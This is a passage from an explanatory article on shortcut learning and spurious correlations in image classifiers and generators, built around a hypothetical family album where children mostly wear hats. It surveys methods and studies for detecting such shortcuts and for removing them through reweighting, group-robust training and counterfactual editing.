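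| DreamBooth with Decoupled Guidance | 0.827 | 0.907 | 0.290 |

Textual Inversion is the best of the first three methods when judged on whole pictures but the worst when judged on the subject alone. The last row shows that the trade-off remains, since adding Decoupled Guidance to DreamBooth improved likeness but slightly weakened the match with the prompt. The prompt score fell further on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 0.309 to 0.285.

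The same bias may affect the evidence against prior preservation. Prior preservation lowered DreamBooth's DINO score from 0.712 to 0.684, which Ruiz and colleagues interpreted as a slight loss of likeness. But they also saw less copying of the surroundings in the reference photos, which by itself would lower a score computed on the whole picture.

Li and colleagues tracked DreamBooth as it trained for too long. The DINO similarity between its images and the training photographs hardly changed even after the model had fully overfitted, so the score did not reveal the overfitting. Developers can make overfitting worse by using such a score to decide when to stop training. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, for example, chose the versions of their models whose pictures most closely matched the training photographs.

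To avoid this, Li and colleagues built a collection of 20 subjects, each with five training photographs and ten separate test photographs. Each test photograph has ten captions that describe everything except the subject, and the researchers compare the picture generated from each caption with the photograph that caption describes. One caption mentions a Santa hat, so the hat counts as part of the scene rather than part of the subject. But if the daughter also wore her straw hat in the test photographs and the captions left it out, a generator that always added the hat would score better because of it.

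Cropping to the subject doesn't remove this problem if the crop includes the hat. CLIP-T won't reliably detect it, because a girl in a hat in the snow still matches "a girl in the snow". The standard DreamBooth test uses objects and pets, and some of its prompts add outfits to the pets, which is easier to check than whether a generator can leave an accessory off.

*MultiCompose* (2026) is closer to what a family would need. It combines several learned subjects in one picture and gives each its own clothes, accessories and held objects. Its benchmark scores identity, correct attributes and misplaced attributes separately, and exposes failures that the usual scores miss. For the daughter, the useful prompts would ask for pictures of her bareheaded.

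## Why the association is hard to detect, and what detects it

If an image generator puts a hat on the daughter in every picture, the fault is visible. A classifier returns only "child" or "adult", and the hat rule gives the correct label for 93% of the photos in the family's own album. The parents are used to seeing their children in hats, so the results don't seem odd to them. Nobody has labelled the hats, so the owner can't compare accuracy on photos with and without hats until someone goes through the album and labels them.

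*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system for inspecting classifiers' mistakes, notes that systematic errors are hard to recognise among thousands of pictures. It distinguishes misleading associations, such as grass with dogs, from missing ones, such as when no black cats appear in the training pictures. The hat album has a misleading association and nearly has a missing one, because hatless children make up only 4% of it.

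### Eight hatless children in a test of 200

Suppose the owner sets aside 200 of the 1,000 pictures at random. On average, they show 72 children in hats, 8 hatless children, 6 adults in hats and 114 hatless adults. The hat rule gets 72 + 114 = 186 of them right, which is 93% again. Getting every hatless child wrong lowers its accuracy by only four points, and blurred or badly lit pictures could easily lower a classifier's accuracy by as much.

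Reporting accuracy by group would expose the hat rule, which gets none of the eight hatless children right. It is much harder to clear a classifier that does well on them. If a classifier gets all n pictures in a group right, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In a test with eight hatless children, a classifier that fails on 31% of such children would still get all eight right 5% of the time.

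| Pictures in the group, all classified correctly | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 6 (adults in hats, test of 200) | 39% |
| 8 (hatless children, test of 200) | 31% |
| 40 (every hatless child in the album) | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |

The owner would need 59 pictures of hatless children to get the figure for that group down to 5%, and the album has only 40. Using all 40 for testing would also leave none for training. The formula assumes that the pictures are independent, so eight shots from one afternoon are weaker evidence than the table indicates.

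### Equal scores, different features

A classifier that uses only faces and gets 93% right in every group would score the same as the hat rule on the held-out test, but only the face classifier would keep that score next door. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently elsewhere, and the developer can't use the held-out test to choose between them.

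They distinguish this from cases where using the wrong feature improves a classifier's score. With the 80% face cue, a classifier must rely on hats to score as well as possible on the album. When faces are as informative as hats, a classifier that ignores hats can score just as well, and something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start the training may decide which classifier the developer gets.

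D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random starting point. On average, two copies gave different labels to 24.5% of ImageNet test pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures, which show objects in unusual positions. Both tests used the same classes. For larger networks with far more pretraining, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. Some of the increase from ImageNet to ObjectNet is expected, because models that make more mistakes have more chances to give different labels.

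An experiment with language gives more direct evidence about shortcuts. Researchers made 100 versions of the language model BERT that rated how similar two sentences were. On the standard test, they reported correlations with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. They also measured how strongly each version linked occupations to men or women. The correlation between those links and US employment figures ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, and it was only weakly related to the test score.

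Ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more on a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test. Two of them matched predicted probabilities to actual disease almost equally well on the four familiar camera types, but differed clearly on the new one. Accuracy alone is therefore insufficient, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also argues. If the family's photo program retrains its classifier every month, a check of the March version is weak evidence about the April version.

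D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check for a specific behaviour that a held-out test can't reveal. A tester can compare accuracy across groups, use pictures from a different source, or change one thing in a picture and see whether the answer changes. Other methods look inside the model or search its mistakes. The methods differ mainly in whether the tester must suspect hats beforehand and whether the album must already contain pictures that break the association.

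| Method | What it takes in | Must the tester suspect hats? | Must the album contain counterexamples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | A picture and the model's internal numbers | In practice, often | No |
| Clusters of heat maps | Heat maps for a whole class | No | No |
| Concept vectors | Example pictures of hats | Yes | No |
| Search for failing groups | Labelled pictures, including mistakes | No | Yes |
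| Counts of words in captions | Captions and the model's ranking of pictures | No | Yes |
| Edited pictures | The same picture with and without a hat | Yes | No, editing creates them |
| Another person's photos | A labelled outside collection | No | No, the outsider supplies them |

### Mapping the pixels behind an answer

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to expose the horse watermark, starts with the score for a class and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer. The shares of the individual pixels add up to the original score:

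score for "horse" = share of pixel 1 + share of pixel 2 + …

A watermark in an otherwise empty corner is easy to spot on a heat map. A hat is harder because it touches the face, so a bright patch over the whole head could mean the model is using either one. Heat maps show where the evidence is but not which property of that area matters, so they are also poorly suited to cues such as colour or compression, which are spread over the whole picture.

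Someone also has to look at the maps, and nobody can study thousands of them carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy, or spectral relevance analysis, which computes a heat map for every picture of a class and groups similar maps, so that a person can examine the groups instead of the individual maps. For horses, SpRAy produced four groups. The maps in one centred on a horse and rider, those in another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and those in the last two on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

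SpRAy also found the blue padding around aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger collections by plotting the groups on a two-dimensional chart for visual inspection.

Someone still has to interpret the groups. Most horse pictures had no tag, so the tagged ones formed separate groups beside the ordinary ones. In the hat family's album, 90% of the children wear hats, so the largest and most normal-looking group would contain the pictures where the model relies on the shortcut. An owner who checked only the small, strange groups would probably look at the hatless children.

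### Testing for a named concept

Concept vectors avoid some of this ambiguity by testing for hats directly. In the best-known method, TCAV, the tester runs example pictures with and without hats through the network and finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two sets. The tester then measures the share of children's pictures for which a small step in the "hat" direction raises the score for "child".

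If the tester takes the example hats from the family's album, where 92% of hats are on children, the "hat" direction will partly be a "child" direction. Hats on shop shelves, coat hooks and adults would be better examples. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report a related problem in networks that first identify named concepts and then base their answers on them. Some of these networks still predicted a concept after researchers had covered the part of the picture that showed it. A number labelled "hat" could similarly depend on whether the photo shows a beach.

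A third approach ranks the training pictures by their influence on an answer. For a picture of a child in a hat, the most influential training pictures might all show other children in hats. Their labels would all be correct, so nothing would look wrong, and the ranking would be much the same whether the classifier relied on the hats or the faces.

### Experiments with planted cues

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all three approaches on models they had deliberately given shortcuts. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays, or named dog breeds. The researchers added a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. In the bone-age pictures, for instance, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

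They confirmed each shortcut by adding the cue to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the cue's class. A model counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the pictures switched. For comparison, they used normal models, in which fewer than 10% switched for each of the three cues.

The researchers then compared four kinds of heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. As a rule of thumb, they treated a similarity of 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. All the pictures used for this table contained the tag.

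| Heat map | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, normal | Knees, relies on tag | Knees, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

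The heat maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map matched the tag better for the normal model than for the one that relied on the tag. So an owner who sees a hat highlighted on a heat map can't conclude that the classifier relies on the hat.

The researchers also simulated a tester who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at pictures without it. They compared the two models' heat maps on these pictures, reasoning that similar maps would give the tester no cause for concern. The similarity was 0.64–0.75 with Guided Backprop and 0.32–0.42 with the other three methods. The lower range is weak by their own rule, so they overstate the case when they say that these maps give no sign of the problem. In practice, though, the tester has only one model and can't make this comparison, and a difference on untagged pictures wouldn't point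 to a tag anyway.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it produced fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they tested only other concepts, the results for the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Influence rankings likewise helped only if the tester knew which pictures to inspect. The heat maps failed to detect the blurred background, and TCAV had trouble detecting it even when the researchers tested for it specifically. A family album could easily contain this cue, since portrait mode on many phones blurs the background and parents may use it mostly for their children.

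#### People using the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model before. Only some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
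|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, but not that of the normal one. A rating of 3 still did not rule the faulty model out. Showing people influential training pictures made them equally lukewarm about both models.

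The study used clean, artificial cues, each tied to one class, and covers methods available by 2022. Its advice still seems right for the hats. A tester who suspects them should examine pictures that contain hats and ask specifically what supports the answer "child".

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many photo programs compare pictures using an encoder trained without labels, so there may be no wrong answers to inspect. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined such encoders with BiLRP, a method that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar by dividing the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each picture. For two photographs of children, it might assign a large share of the score to the pair of hats and only a small share to the pair of faces.

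The first case was PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images. They trained a classifier on its output to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using 2,597 images from the NIH, all without the disease, and 535 from a collection on GitHub. The classifier scored 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It got every NIH image right, but on the GitHub images it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the people who didn't have it. BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-19 images to written annotations on the X-rays. Unlike the breakdown by source, this required no record of where the images came from.

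General-purpose encoders had similar faults. When comparing garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of the pictures. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching crops of the same picture, used the truck itself. With pictures of fish, however, all three responded to the people holding the fish.

The researchers then changed the test pictures to see whether accuracy changed. Adding the logo to every truck picture lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. On fish pictures that all included people, with equal numbers per class, SimCLR's accuracy dropped from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. Pictures with people may be harder in other ways, but a network trained with labels was generally more stable, which makes the association a more convincing explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the models' reliance on these features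 mainly to the training methods. Names, faces and written words help CLIP match pictures with captions, and people near the centre of a picture tend to remain after cropping.

In another case, a simple program looked for manufacturing defects by comparing each product photo with photos of flawless products. It missed 4% of defects in the original test, but 26% after the researchers switched to a resizing method that produces cleaner images. The program had relied on fine pixel patterns that the new method removed. A photo program could have the same problem after an update that changes how it shrinks pictures.

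A shortcut in an encoder can affect everything built on it, including face grouping, search and the child-or-adult classifier. BiLRP can help locate a possible shortcut, but someone still has to choose the image pairs and interpret the links. Results on the altered test pictures are stronger evidence that the shortcut matters.

### Clues in the mistakes

If a classifier has labelled test pictures, a program can search its mistakes for a common feature. Domino, an influential method that does this, looks for groups of similar pictures on which the model does badly, and describes each group using a network that matches pictures with text. For the hat album, a successful description might be "a child with bare hair indoors".

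*GH-ESD* (2025) argues that grouping similar pictures is not enough to diagnose programs that locate objects, because their errors often depend on how objects are arranged. It uses a language model to propose possible causes, finds matching examples and checks statistically whether errors are more common among them. In a family album, one possible cause would be "a child partly hidden behind an adult".

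Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use mistakes to find the cue inside the network. Their program cuts patches from the pictures that a classifier assigned to one class and sorts the network's responses into about ten recurring concepts. It then takes each mistake and nudges the internal numbers in the direction that would correct it. A spurious concept should appear when the program corrects a missed child, and disappear when it corrects an adult wrongly labelled "child":

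score = ½ × (share of missed children where the concept appears + share of false "children" where it disappears)

Changes in the opposite direction are subtracted from each share. Suppose the hat rule misclassifies all 8 hatless children and all 6 adults in hats. If correcting these mistakes adds the hat concept for 7 of the children and removes it for 5 of the adults, the score is ½ × (7/8 + 5/6) ≈ 0.85. A concept for faces should score lower, because the misclassified children already have childlike faces.

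Vitry and colleagues treat scores above 0.55 as suspicious. On Waterbirds, the concepts that passed this threshold mostly showed backgrounds. On CelebA, the concepts above it had an average correlation with gender of only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other concepts. Gender involves many parts of a picture, so small patches may not capture it. A hat is more compact and might be easier to detect, but nobody has tested one.

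Methods that search a model's mistakes only work if the model gets some correctly labelled pictures wrong. If every child in the test set wears a hat and no adult does, a model that labels anyone in a hat as a child makes no mistakes, so there is nothing to search. Even the few counterexamples in the training pictures may not help, because a large network may have memorised them and so label them correctly.

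Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses that memorisation for detection. A fully trained network handles most pictures by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, so its predictions for them change more easily. Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to every training picture and flags those whose predicted label changes. The method needs only two runs of the network per picture and no labels for the spurious feature.

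Retraining with extra weight on the flagged pictures raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups, so the list of flagged pictures must have been fairly good. In a family album, the list would probably also include blurred and wrongly labelled pictures. The owner would have to look through it, which is manageable, and several flagged pictures of bareheaded children would be a strong hint of a spurious association.

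### Letting captions suggest the cue

Captioning programs can name cues that the family overlooks. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, use them to audit models that rank pictures by how well they match a word. Their program captions every picture of a subject, extracts the objects, descriptions and settings, and merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television". It then compares how often each item appears in the top-ranked pictures and in the whole set:

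difference for "hat" = share of hats in the top results − share of hats in all the pictures

The program reports a difference if it stays clearly above or below zero when the researchers repeatedly resample the data, and usually only if it exceeds five percentage points. The same calculation would work for a child-or-adult classifier, by ranking pictures of children by the probability the classifier assigns to "child".

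This comparison would work much better on the neighbours' album, however. If hats dominate the ranking, the top 80 pictures of children could all show hats in both albums. That would be 10 points above the overall rate in the family's album, where 90% of the children wear hats, and 80 points above it in the neighbours' album, where 20% do.

Parent and colleagues show that mistakes in captions needn't reverse the result. If the captioner mentions 60% of the hats and invents one for 5% of bare heads, the expected difference shrinks to 60% − 5% = 55% of its true size but keeps the same sign. The 80-point difference becomes 44 points, and the family's 10-point difference becomes 5.5, barely above the reporting threshold.

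This argument assumes that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rate in the top results as in the whole set, but the captioner may itself associate hats with children. Suppose it mentions 80% of the hats on the neighbours' children but only 40% of those on adults, and never mentions a hat that isn't there. If a search for "happy" returned only photos of the children, captions would mention hats in 16% of the top results and about 11% of the whole album, even though the true figure is 20% for both. The audit would then attribute the captioner's bias to the search model.

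In tests on face pictures, one model ranked smiling people higher for the query "person". Of the 15 differences that the researchers could check on a second set of faces, 14 had the same sign, which suggests that the differences came from the models more than from the pictures. But captions rarely mention compression, camera type or a slight blur, so the method will miss such cues.

Like SpurLens, other recent tools describe the suspected cue in words, and some then test it. *TExplain* (2023) uses a language model to turn a classifier's internal features into word clouds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a multimodal language model to propose which attributes a vision model relies on, test the proposal on new pictures and revise it if the results don't fit. On a benchmark with 18 types of reliance, this method consistently did better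 than versions without the revision step. The benchmark uses known, deliberately planted reliances, so its results can't show how often the method would find the one cue that matters in a real album.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) compares the links between concepts inside a network with how often those concepts occur together in pictures. It marks a concept as spurious if the network relies on it to recognize a class but the concept and the class rarely occur together in an unbiased collection. The family's album can't serve as that collection, because hats and children occur together constantly in it and the hat would not be marked as spurious.

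### Changing the picture, or the album

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that the original Clever Hans, a horse, could not answer when he couldn't see a human face. The equivalent test for the family's classifier is to change only the hat and see whether the answer changes.

Eight hatless children are too few for a reliable test, but editing photos can provide more counterexamples. Adding hats to 60 of the album's 570 bareheaded adults takes an afternoon. A model that labels anyone in a hat a child would change all 60 labels from "adult" to "child". If none of the labels change, the true rate of such changes for this kind of edit is plausibly no higher than about 5%.

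*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses an image generator to add or remove facial attributes and records how a classifier's score changes. One example is similar to the hats because it involves estimating age from faces with something over the forehead. Before retraining, the age classifier was 68% accurate on pictures edited to include bangs.

Editing can also help when the tester has only a rough list of suspected features. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) alters a face picture until one classifier's answer changes, then runs other classifiers on the altered picture. If changing the answer from "child" to "adult" also lowers the output of a hat detector, the two classifiers probably depend on some of the same features. The error could be in the hat detector, though, if it has learned to respond to children's faces.

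An edit may change more than the tester intended. A generator that associates hats with children might make an adult's face look younger when it adds a hat, and a clumsy edit could confuse any classifier. As a control for the second problem, the tester can add headphones instead of a hat. If headphones change the classifier's answer about as often as a hat does, the effect isn't specific to hats.

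Testing on photos from another household requires no editing. A random 200 of the neighbours' photos would include, on average, 64 hatless children and 24 adults in hats, compared with the family's 8 and 6. If a face classifier got all 64 hatless children right, its highest plausible error rate for that group would be under 5%.

Testing the model on another family's album can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the shortcut. The other family may have darker rooms, older children or a different camera, and any of these could lower accuracy. A good score is weak evidence that there is no shortcut if the two families share habits, such as going to the same beach.

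### A procedure for a small collection

The owner of the hat album could combine these methods without much equipment. Ahn and colleagues divide the work into diagnosing errors, forming a hypothesis, checking it and repairing the model. With few counterexamples, though, it makes sense to look for possible spurious associations in the album before looking for the model's errors.

1. Write down where the classifier will be used and which cues might go with each label there and in the album. Include clothes, places, seasons, poses, cameras and background blur. Ask someone outside the family to look through a hundred random pictures and describe what the children have in common. A captioning program can add more candidates.

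2. Count the four groups for each serious suspect. At two seconds a picture, marking hats in 1,000 photographs takes about 33 minutes. Work out the score of a rule that uses only the suspected cue, and keep it beside every score the classifier gets.

3. Set aside whole outings for testing, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides. Report the number of pictures and the accuracy for each group, and use the formula above to see how much a perfect score is worth. "Eight out of eight" is more honest than "100%".

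4. Photograph some willing relatives and friends with a hat on and off, a minute apart in the same spot. Include adults and children. Ten people are too few to estimate an error rate, since ten perfect results still allow one of about 26%, but these are real hats on real heads.

5. Add hats to about 60 bareheaded adults and remove them from about 60 children, with headphones or a similar object as a control. Count how many answers change. Then edit a few of the staged photographs in the same way and compare the results with the real ones, to check that the edits are a fair substitute.

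6. Borrow labelled pictures from at least one household with different habits, with permission. Aim for about 60 hatless children and 60 adults in hats, spread over as many people and occasions as possible.

7. Look through the mistakes, the answers that a slight disturbance changes, and some heat maps. Treat anything odd as a new suspect and return to step 2. A normal-looking heat map is no reason to skip the edited pictures.

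8. Train the classifier several times from different random starting points and repeat the tests on each version. If the versions differ, the album doesn't settle which features to use, and the owner should test whichever version the program will actually run.

For a generator, the owner can replace steps 3 to 6 by counting hats. The owner makes 60 pictures from "a photo of a zwx girl" and 60 from "a photo of a girl", and compares how many in each set show a hat. The owner then asks for 60 pictures of the daughter bareheaded, some on the beach and some in places where she never wore a hat, and counts the hats again.

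## Ways to prevent or remove the association

If the owner of the hat album tests the classifier and finds that it relies on hats, there are several possible remedies. The choice depends on whether the owner has labels for the hats, pictures that break the association, or only a person who can say what "child" was supposed to mean.

### With labels for the hats

The most direct remedy is to take more photographs of hatless children and of adults in hats. Fewer are needed than one might expect. Suppose again that the classifier can use the hat and a face cue that is right 80% of the time. Its best guess follows the face whenever the two disagree if:

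0.8 × hatless children > 0.2 × 570 hatless adults, so at least 143 hatless children

0.8 × adults in hats > 0.2 × 360 children in hats, so at least 91 adults in hats

The album has 40 and 30, so 164 new pictures would be enough. Making hats completely uninformative would take more than 800. These figures apply to the best possible classifier, and a network that tends to rely on easy cues may need more. The new pictures should also come from many occasions.

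An owner who can't take new pictures can make the existing ones count differently. Equal weight for each group gives the following.

| Group | Pictures | Weight of each picture | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in hats | 360 | 0.69 | 250 |
| Children without hats | 40 | 6.25 | 250 |
| Adults in hats | 30 | 8.33 | 250 |
| Adults without hats | 570 | 0.44 | 250 |

P(child given hat) = 250 / 500 = 50%

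A classifier that uses only the hat now has an average loss of 0.69, the same as guessing, while one that uses only the face has 0.50. The price is that 70 pictures carry half the total weight. Each adult in a hat counts as much as 19 hatless adults, so one wrong label in that group does 19 times the damage. Statisticians have a formula for what unequal weights cost:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / 3,929 ≈ 255

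The reweighted album is therefore equivalent to about 255 equally weighted pictures, before accounting for bursts. Discarding pictures until every group has 30 would leave 120.

Balancing the groups in the training data usually helps, but not always. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 40% of the examples from each of ten skewed collections. In seven collections, drawing as evenly from the groups as their sizes allowed gave better worst-group accuracy than drawing at random. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.2% to 83.3%. In the other three collections, two of them text collections, it fell by between 3 and 5 points.

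#### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa's team, who introduced this version in 2019, also added a term for group size:

choose the model that minimises the largest value, over groups g, of (average loss on g + C / √n_g)

Here n_g is the number of pictures in the group and C is a setting. The added term gives more weight to small groups, where a model usually does worse on new pictures than on its training pictures. With C = 1, the term is 0.18 for the 30 adults in hats and 0.04 for the 570 hatless adults.

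A classifier that uses only the hat frequencies has an average loss of 0.25 on the album, but a loss of 2.72 on hatless children. A classifier that uses only the face has a loss of 0.50 in every group. Group DRO favors the face classifier because it minimizes the highest group loss, rather than the average loss that ordinary training minimizes. In practice, each training step uses all the groups and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high.

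Like reweighting, this method fails if the network memorises the 70 counterexamples, because its loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa's team therefore combined the method with a strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping.

#### Changing only the end of the network

Deep feature reweighting keeps the trained network and retrains its last layer on a small balanced set. It assumes that ordinary training has already taught the network to extract the face, and that only the last layer gives the hat too much weight. The localisation experiments on hair colour fit that assumption, because training the last layer on clean data removed most of the extra error. The balanced set should contain only pictures the network hasn't trained on. For the hat album, that means holding back some of the 70 counterexamples from the first round of training.

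Two further methods start from the "hat" direction that a concept vector gives. P-ClArC sets every picture to the same position along that direction, the average for hatless pictures:

new numbers = old numbers − (their component along "hat") + (the average such component for hatless pictures)

RR-ClArC instead continues training with a penalty on how much the answer changes along the "hat" direction. Both methods need hat labels for a sample of pictures, all from one class so that the direction doesn't also capture "child". P-ClArC also assumes that the hat and face directions are roughly at right angles, because otherwise removing the hat direction also removes some information about the face.

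### Without labels for the hats

A first model's mistakes can stand in for the missing labels. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, trains a weak model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the pictures the first one misclassified. If the first model learns exactly the hat rule, its mistakes are the 70 counterexamples. If it also misclassifies 5% of the other pictures because they are blurred or dark, those pictures make up 40% of its mistakes, and extra weight on them teaches the second model little about faces. The developer must also stop training the first model before it memorises the exceptions, and still needs some group labels to choose the settings.

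Another way to guess the groups is to sort heat maps into clusters, as SpRAy does. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, tested SpRAy on collections about the size of the hat album. It worked almost perfectly when the spurious feature was a bright or dark background. When the feature was the opacity of a watermark on portraits, only 20% of the pictures that SpRAy assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. When it was gender, the researchers got no usable groups. Most of the good results required someone to draw the clusters by hand.

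#### Finding the concept first

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) presents DISC, a program that looks for a cue that can be named instead of a list of pictures. DISC starts with a bank of concepts such as "bed" or "tree", each illustrated by pictures from an image generator. It divides the training pictures into clusters and computes how strongly training on each cluster alone would push the model towards each concept.

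sensitivity of a concept = variance of that push across the clusters

The idea is that a cat's shape matters in every cluster of cat pictures, while a bed matters only in some. The program might find that hats strongly favour "child" in the beach pictures but only weakly in the indoor ones. It would then blend pictures of hats into the adults' photographs until hats no longer favoured "child". Wu and colleagues add the cue to the other class because deleting it from the first can introduce noise.

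They report beating the best earlier methods by 7.5% on an object-recognition task and 9.6% on skin lesions. One weakness is that core features can also vary between clusters. If only the outdoor pictures show people's legs, body proportions could look as unstable as hats. The bank must also contain the right concept, and it is unlikely to include "the slight blur of the old camera". CoBalT, a 2024 method, avoids the bank by discovering recurring visual concepts without naming them and then balancing how often they appear in each class.

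#### Removing pictures

A family might prefer to delete pictures. Researchers at North Carolina State University reported in 2025 that networks learn a spurious association mainly from a handful of the pictures that contain the spurious feature. Removing the pictures that were hardest to learn, a small share of the training data, weakened the association without anyone having to identify it. This is consistent with the purple tent example, where a model relies on the tent most when the daughter's face is hard to recognize.

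Dharmasiri and colleagues give almost the opposite advice, which is to keep the hard pictures. They studied coresets, small subsets meant to train a model about as well as the full collection, using five measures of difficulty. They describe the skew of a subset by its bias level:

bias level = the largest value, over labels and features, of P(feature given label) / P(feature)

This ratio is 0.90 / 0.39 ≈ 2.3 for the hat album and 1 for the neighbours'. The researchers kept 10% of the examples from a version of UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of cars, in which the spurious feature was an accompanying object. A random subset had a bias level of 1.92. Keeping the pictures that a trained model found easiest raised it to 2.0, and keeping the hardest lowered it to 1.54. Choosing pictures by their distance from similar pictures, rather than by a model's errors, left it at 1.92 or 1.93.

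Training on a less skewed subset did not reliably produce a better classifier. These are some of the worst-group accuracies when the researchers kept 40% of each collection and measured difficulty by the model's error.

| Collection | Random | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| UrbanCars, spurious background | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
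| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA hair | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Choosing the hardest examples worked better than choosing at random in six of the ten collections, equally well in one and worse in three. It also worked badly in very small subsets, even though those subsets had the lowest bias levels. When equal numbers were taken from each group, choosing the hardest examples gave similar or worse results than choosing at random within the groups. Hard examples include mislabeled pictures and pictures too unusual to learn from, and leaving out the hardest 3% improved results in several of the small subsets.

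The two studies probably disagree because which pictures are "hard" depends on what the model has already learned. Once a model relies on hats, a hatless child is hard and a child in a hat seen from behind is easy, so the owner should keep the hard pictures. If the model has barely learned to use hats, the view from behind is the hard one, and the owner should delete the hard pictures. An owner who doesn't know which case applies shouldn't delete anything based on a difficulty score, because the album has only 40 pictures of hatless children.

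### When no picture breaks the association

If every child in the album wears a hat and no adult does, "child" could mean a young person or a person in a hat, and both meanings fit every label. Wu and colleagues concede that their own method has this problem. If a bed appears in every cat picture, nothing in the data shows which of the two is the cat. More training or a better network can't help, so the missing information has to come from outside the album.

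HappyFaces, a benchmark that the company Aligned AI released in 2022, is a simple example of the problem. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always come with the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling ones with "SAD", so the label could refer to the expression or to the word. A second set of pictures, without labels, includes faces that contradict the words. The model has to learn both classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, and a person then says which was intended.

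The hat family could do the same with little effort. A program would train one classifier that relies on hats and another that relies on faces, then look for a new photograph on which they disagree, such as one of an uncle in a sun hat. One answer from the owner would decide between the two. With 32 candidate rules, it would take at least five answers. The right rule must also be among the candidates, and coming up with it is the hard part.

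In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), an image generator changes each training picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, either a person or another model, then checks the new answer. If the generator has put a hat on a bareheaded man and the classifier now labels him a child, the teacher corrects the label to "adult", and the program adds the picture to the training set with that label. If the generator has made his face young, the teacher accepts the new answer and the program discards the picture. Because CFKD creates counterexamples to whatever the classifier currently relies on, it can work even if the album has none.

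### A comparison on small, very skewed collections

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four of the methods that need group labels. Their conditions were harsh and fairly close to a family's. They used five collections:

- synthetic squares, with background brightness as the spurious feature
- smiling and unsmiling portraits, with the opacity of a watermark
- blond and other hair, with gender
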